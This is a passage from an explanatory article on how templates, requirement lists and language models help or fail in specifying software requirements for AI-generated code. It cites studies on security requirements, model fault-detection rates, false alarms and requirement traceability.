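The grid wouldn't reveal the missing confidentiality rule, though, because the "read" cell is already full. It would need separate cells for a patient's own results and other people's, so its designer would have to know that this distinction matters.

### Who fills in the template

Templates have the same limitation. A heading such as "negative requirements" prompts someone to think about what the system must not do, but doesn't supply the answer. The clinic's manager, who had thought confidentiality too obvious to mention, could answer at once. A programmer who has never worked in healthcare would probably think of confidentiality too, but might not know that a laboratory must keep the original result when it corrects one. That programmer couldn't learn the aircraft standard's rule about DEADLINE_MISSED from any heading.

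Researchers were trying to give analysts this kind of help before today's language models. In *Identifying the implied*, Riaz, King and colleagues (2017) evaluated a process that suggests templates for security requirements based on what a system does. They tested it first in a graduate security class and then in three further experiments. The templates contain general security knowledge, and the analyst adapts them to the system.

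A prepared list also omits whatever its author didn't know or think of. In one BaxBench scenario, an attacker could stall the application with a search pattern that takes an extremely long time to process. Farinha's server returned 41 requirements for that scenario, but none addressed this weakness. The application failed the test, although the same model passed it when the prompt named the weakness.

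Language models can supply some of the missing knowledge, as the hardware experiment showed, but they are bad at judging whether a requirement is right for a particular system. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic check requirements against a standard set of quality criteria, 100 times each. One set of requirements described a robotic arm for the International Space Station. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the faults that experts had identified. The models almost always failed to flag unnecessary or incorrect requirements, the faults that take the most engineering judgement to spot. Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones.

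### False alarms and long specifications

The same Anthropic model raised false alarms in 11% of cases. When real faults are uncommon, false alarms can outnumber the faults it finds. Suppose it made 1,000 checks and 100 of them concerned a real fault (an invented proportion). It would find 47 of the faults and raise 0.11 × 900 = 99 false alarms, so about two out of three warnings would be wrong. Each false alarm takes up the client's time, as a needless clarifying question does. Someone in a hurry might also accept the suggestion and add an unsupported assumption to the specification.

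Tests used to enforce requirements can also raise false alarms and reject correct code. When Chen and colleagues had models write tests from a program's description, only 19% to 42% of correct programs passed, because the tests required behaviour that the description never mentioned.

A different problem with long specifications is that much of the text may never influence the code. Farinha's server returned between 45,000 and 76,000 characters per task. In 41 of the 59 DualGauge sessions, Claude Code saved the response to a file and read only part of it. For the BaxBench comparison in the table, Farinha had another agent select the relevant requirements first, and it typically kept 18 of 39.

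People also leave requirements out of their prompts. In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, participants with the full template mentioned only 60% of the items they had specified when they prompted ChatGPT. Across both template groups, participants who carried over more of their specification failed fewer tests on average (14.06 against 19.46), but the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. Pasting in the whole specification doesn't fully solve the problem, since models in an earlier study followed each requirement less reliably when the prompt contained many.

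Requirement identifiers make it easier to check which requirements made it into the code. In Farinha's BaxBench run, 27 of the 28 generated programs had comments citing requirement identifiers. For a sample of identifiers that each corresponded to a single protection, a text search found the protection in the same file for 95% of the citations. The search did not test whether the protection worked. A reviewer at the clinic could use the same method to find the code for "patients see only their own results", if someone had put that rule on the list.
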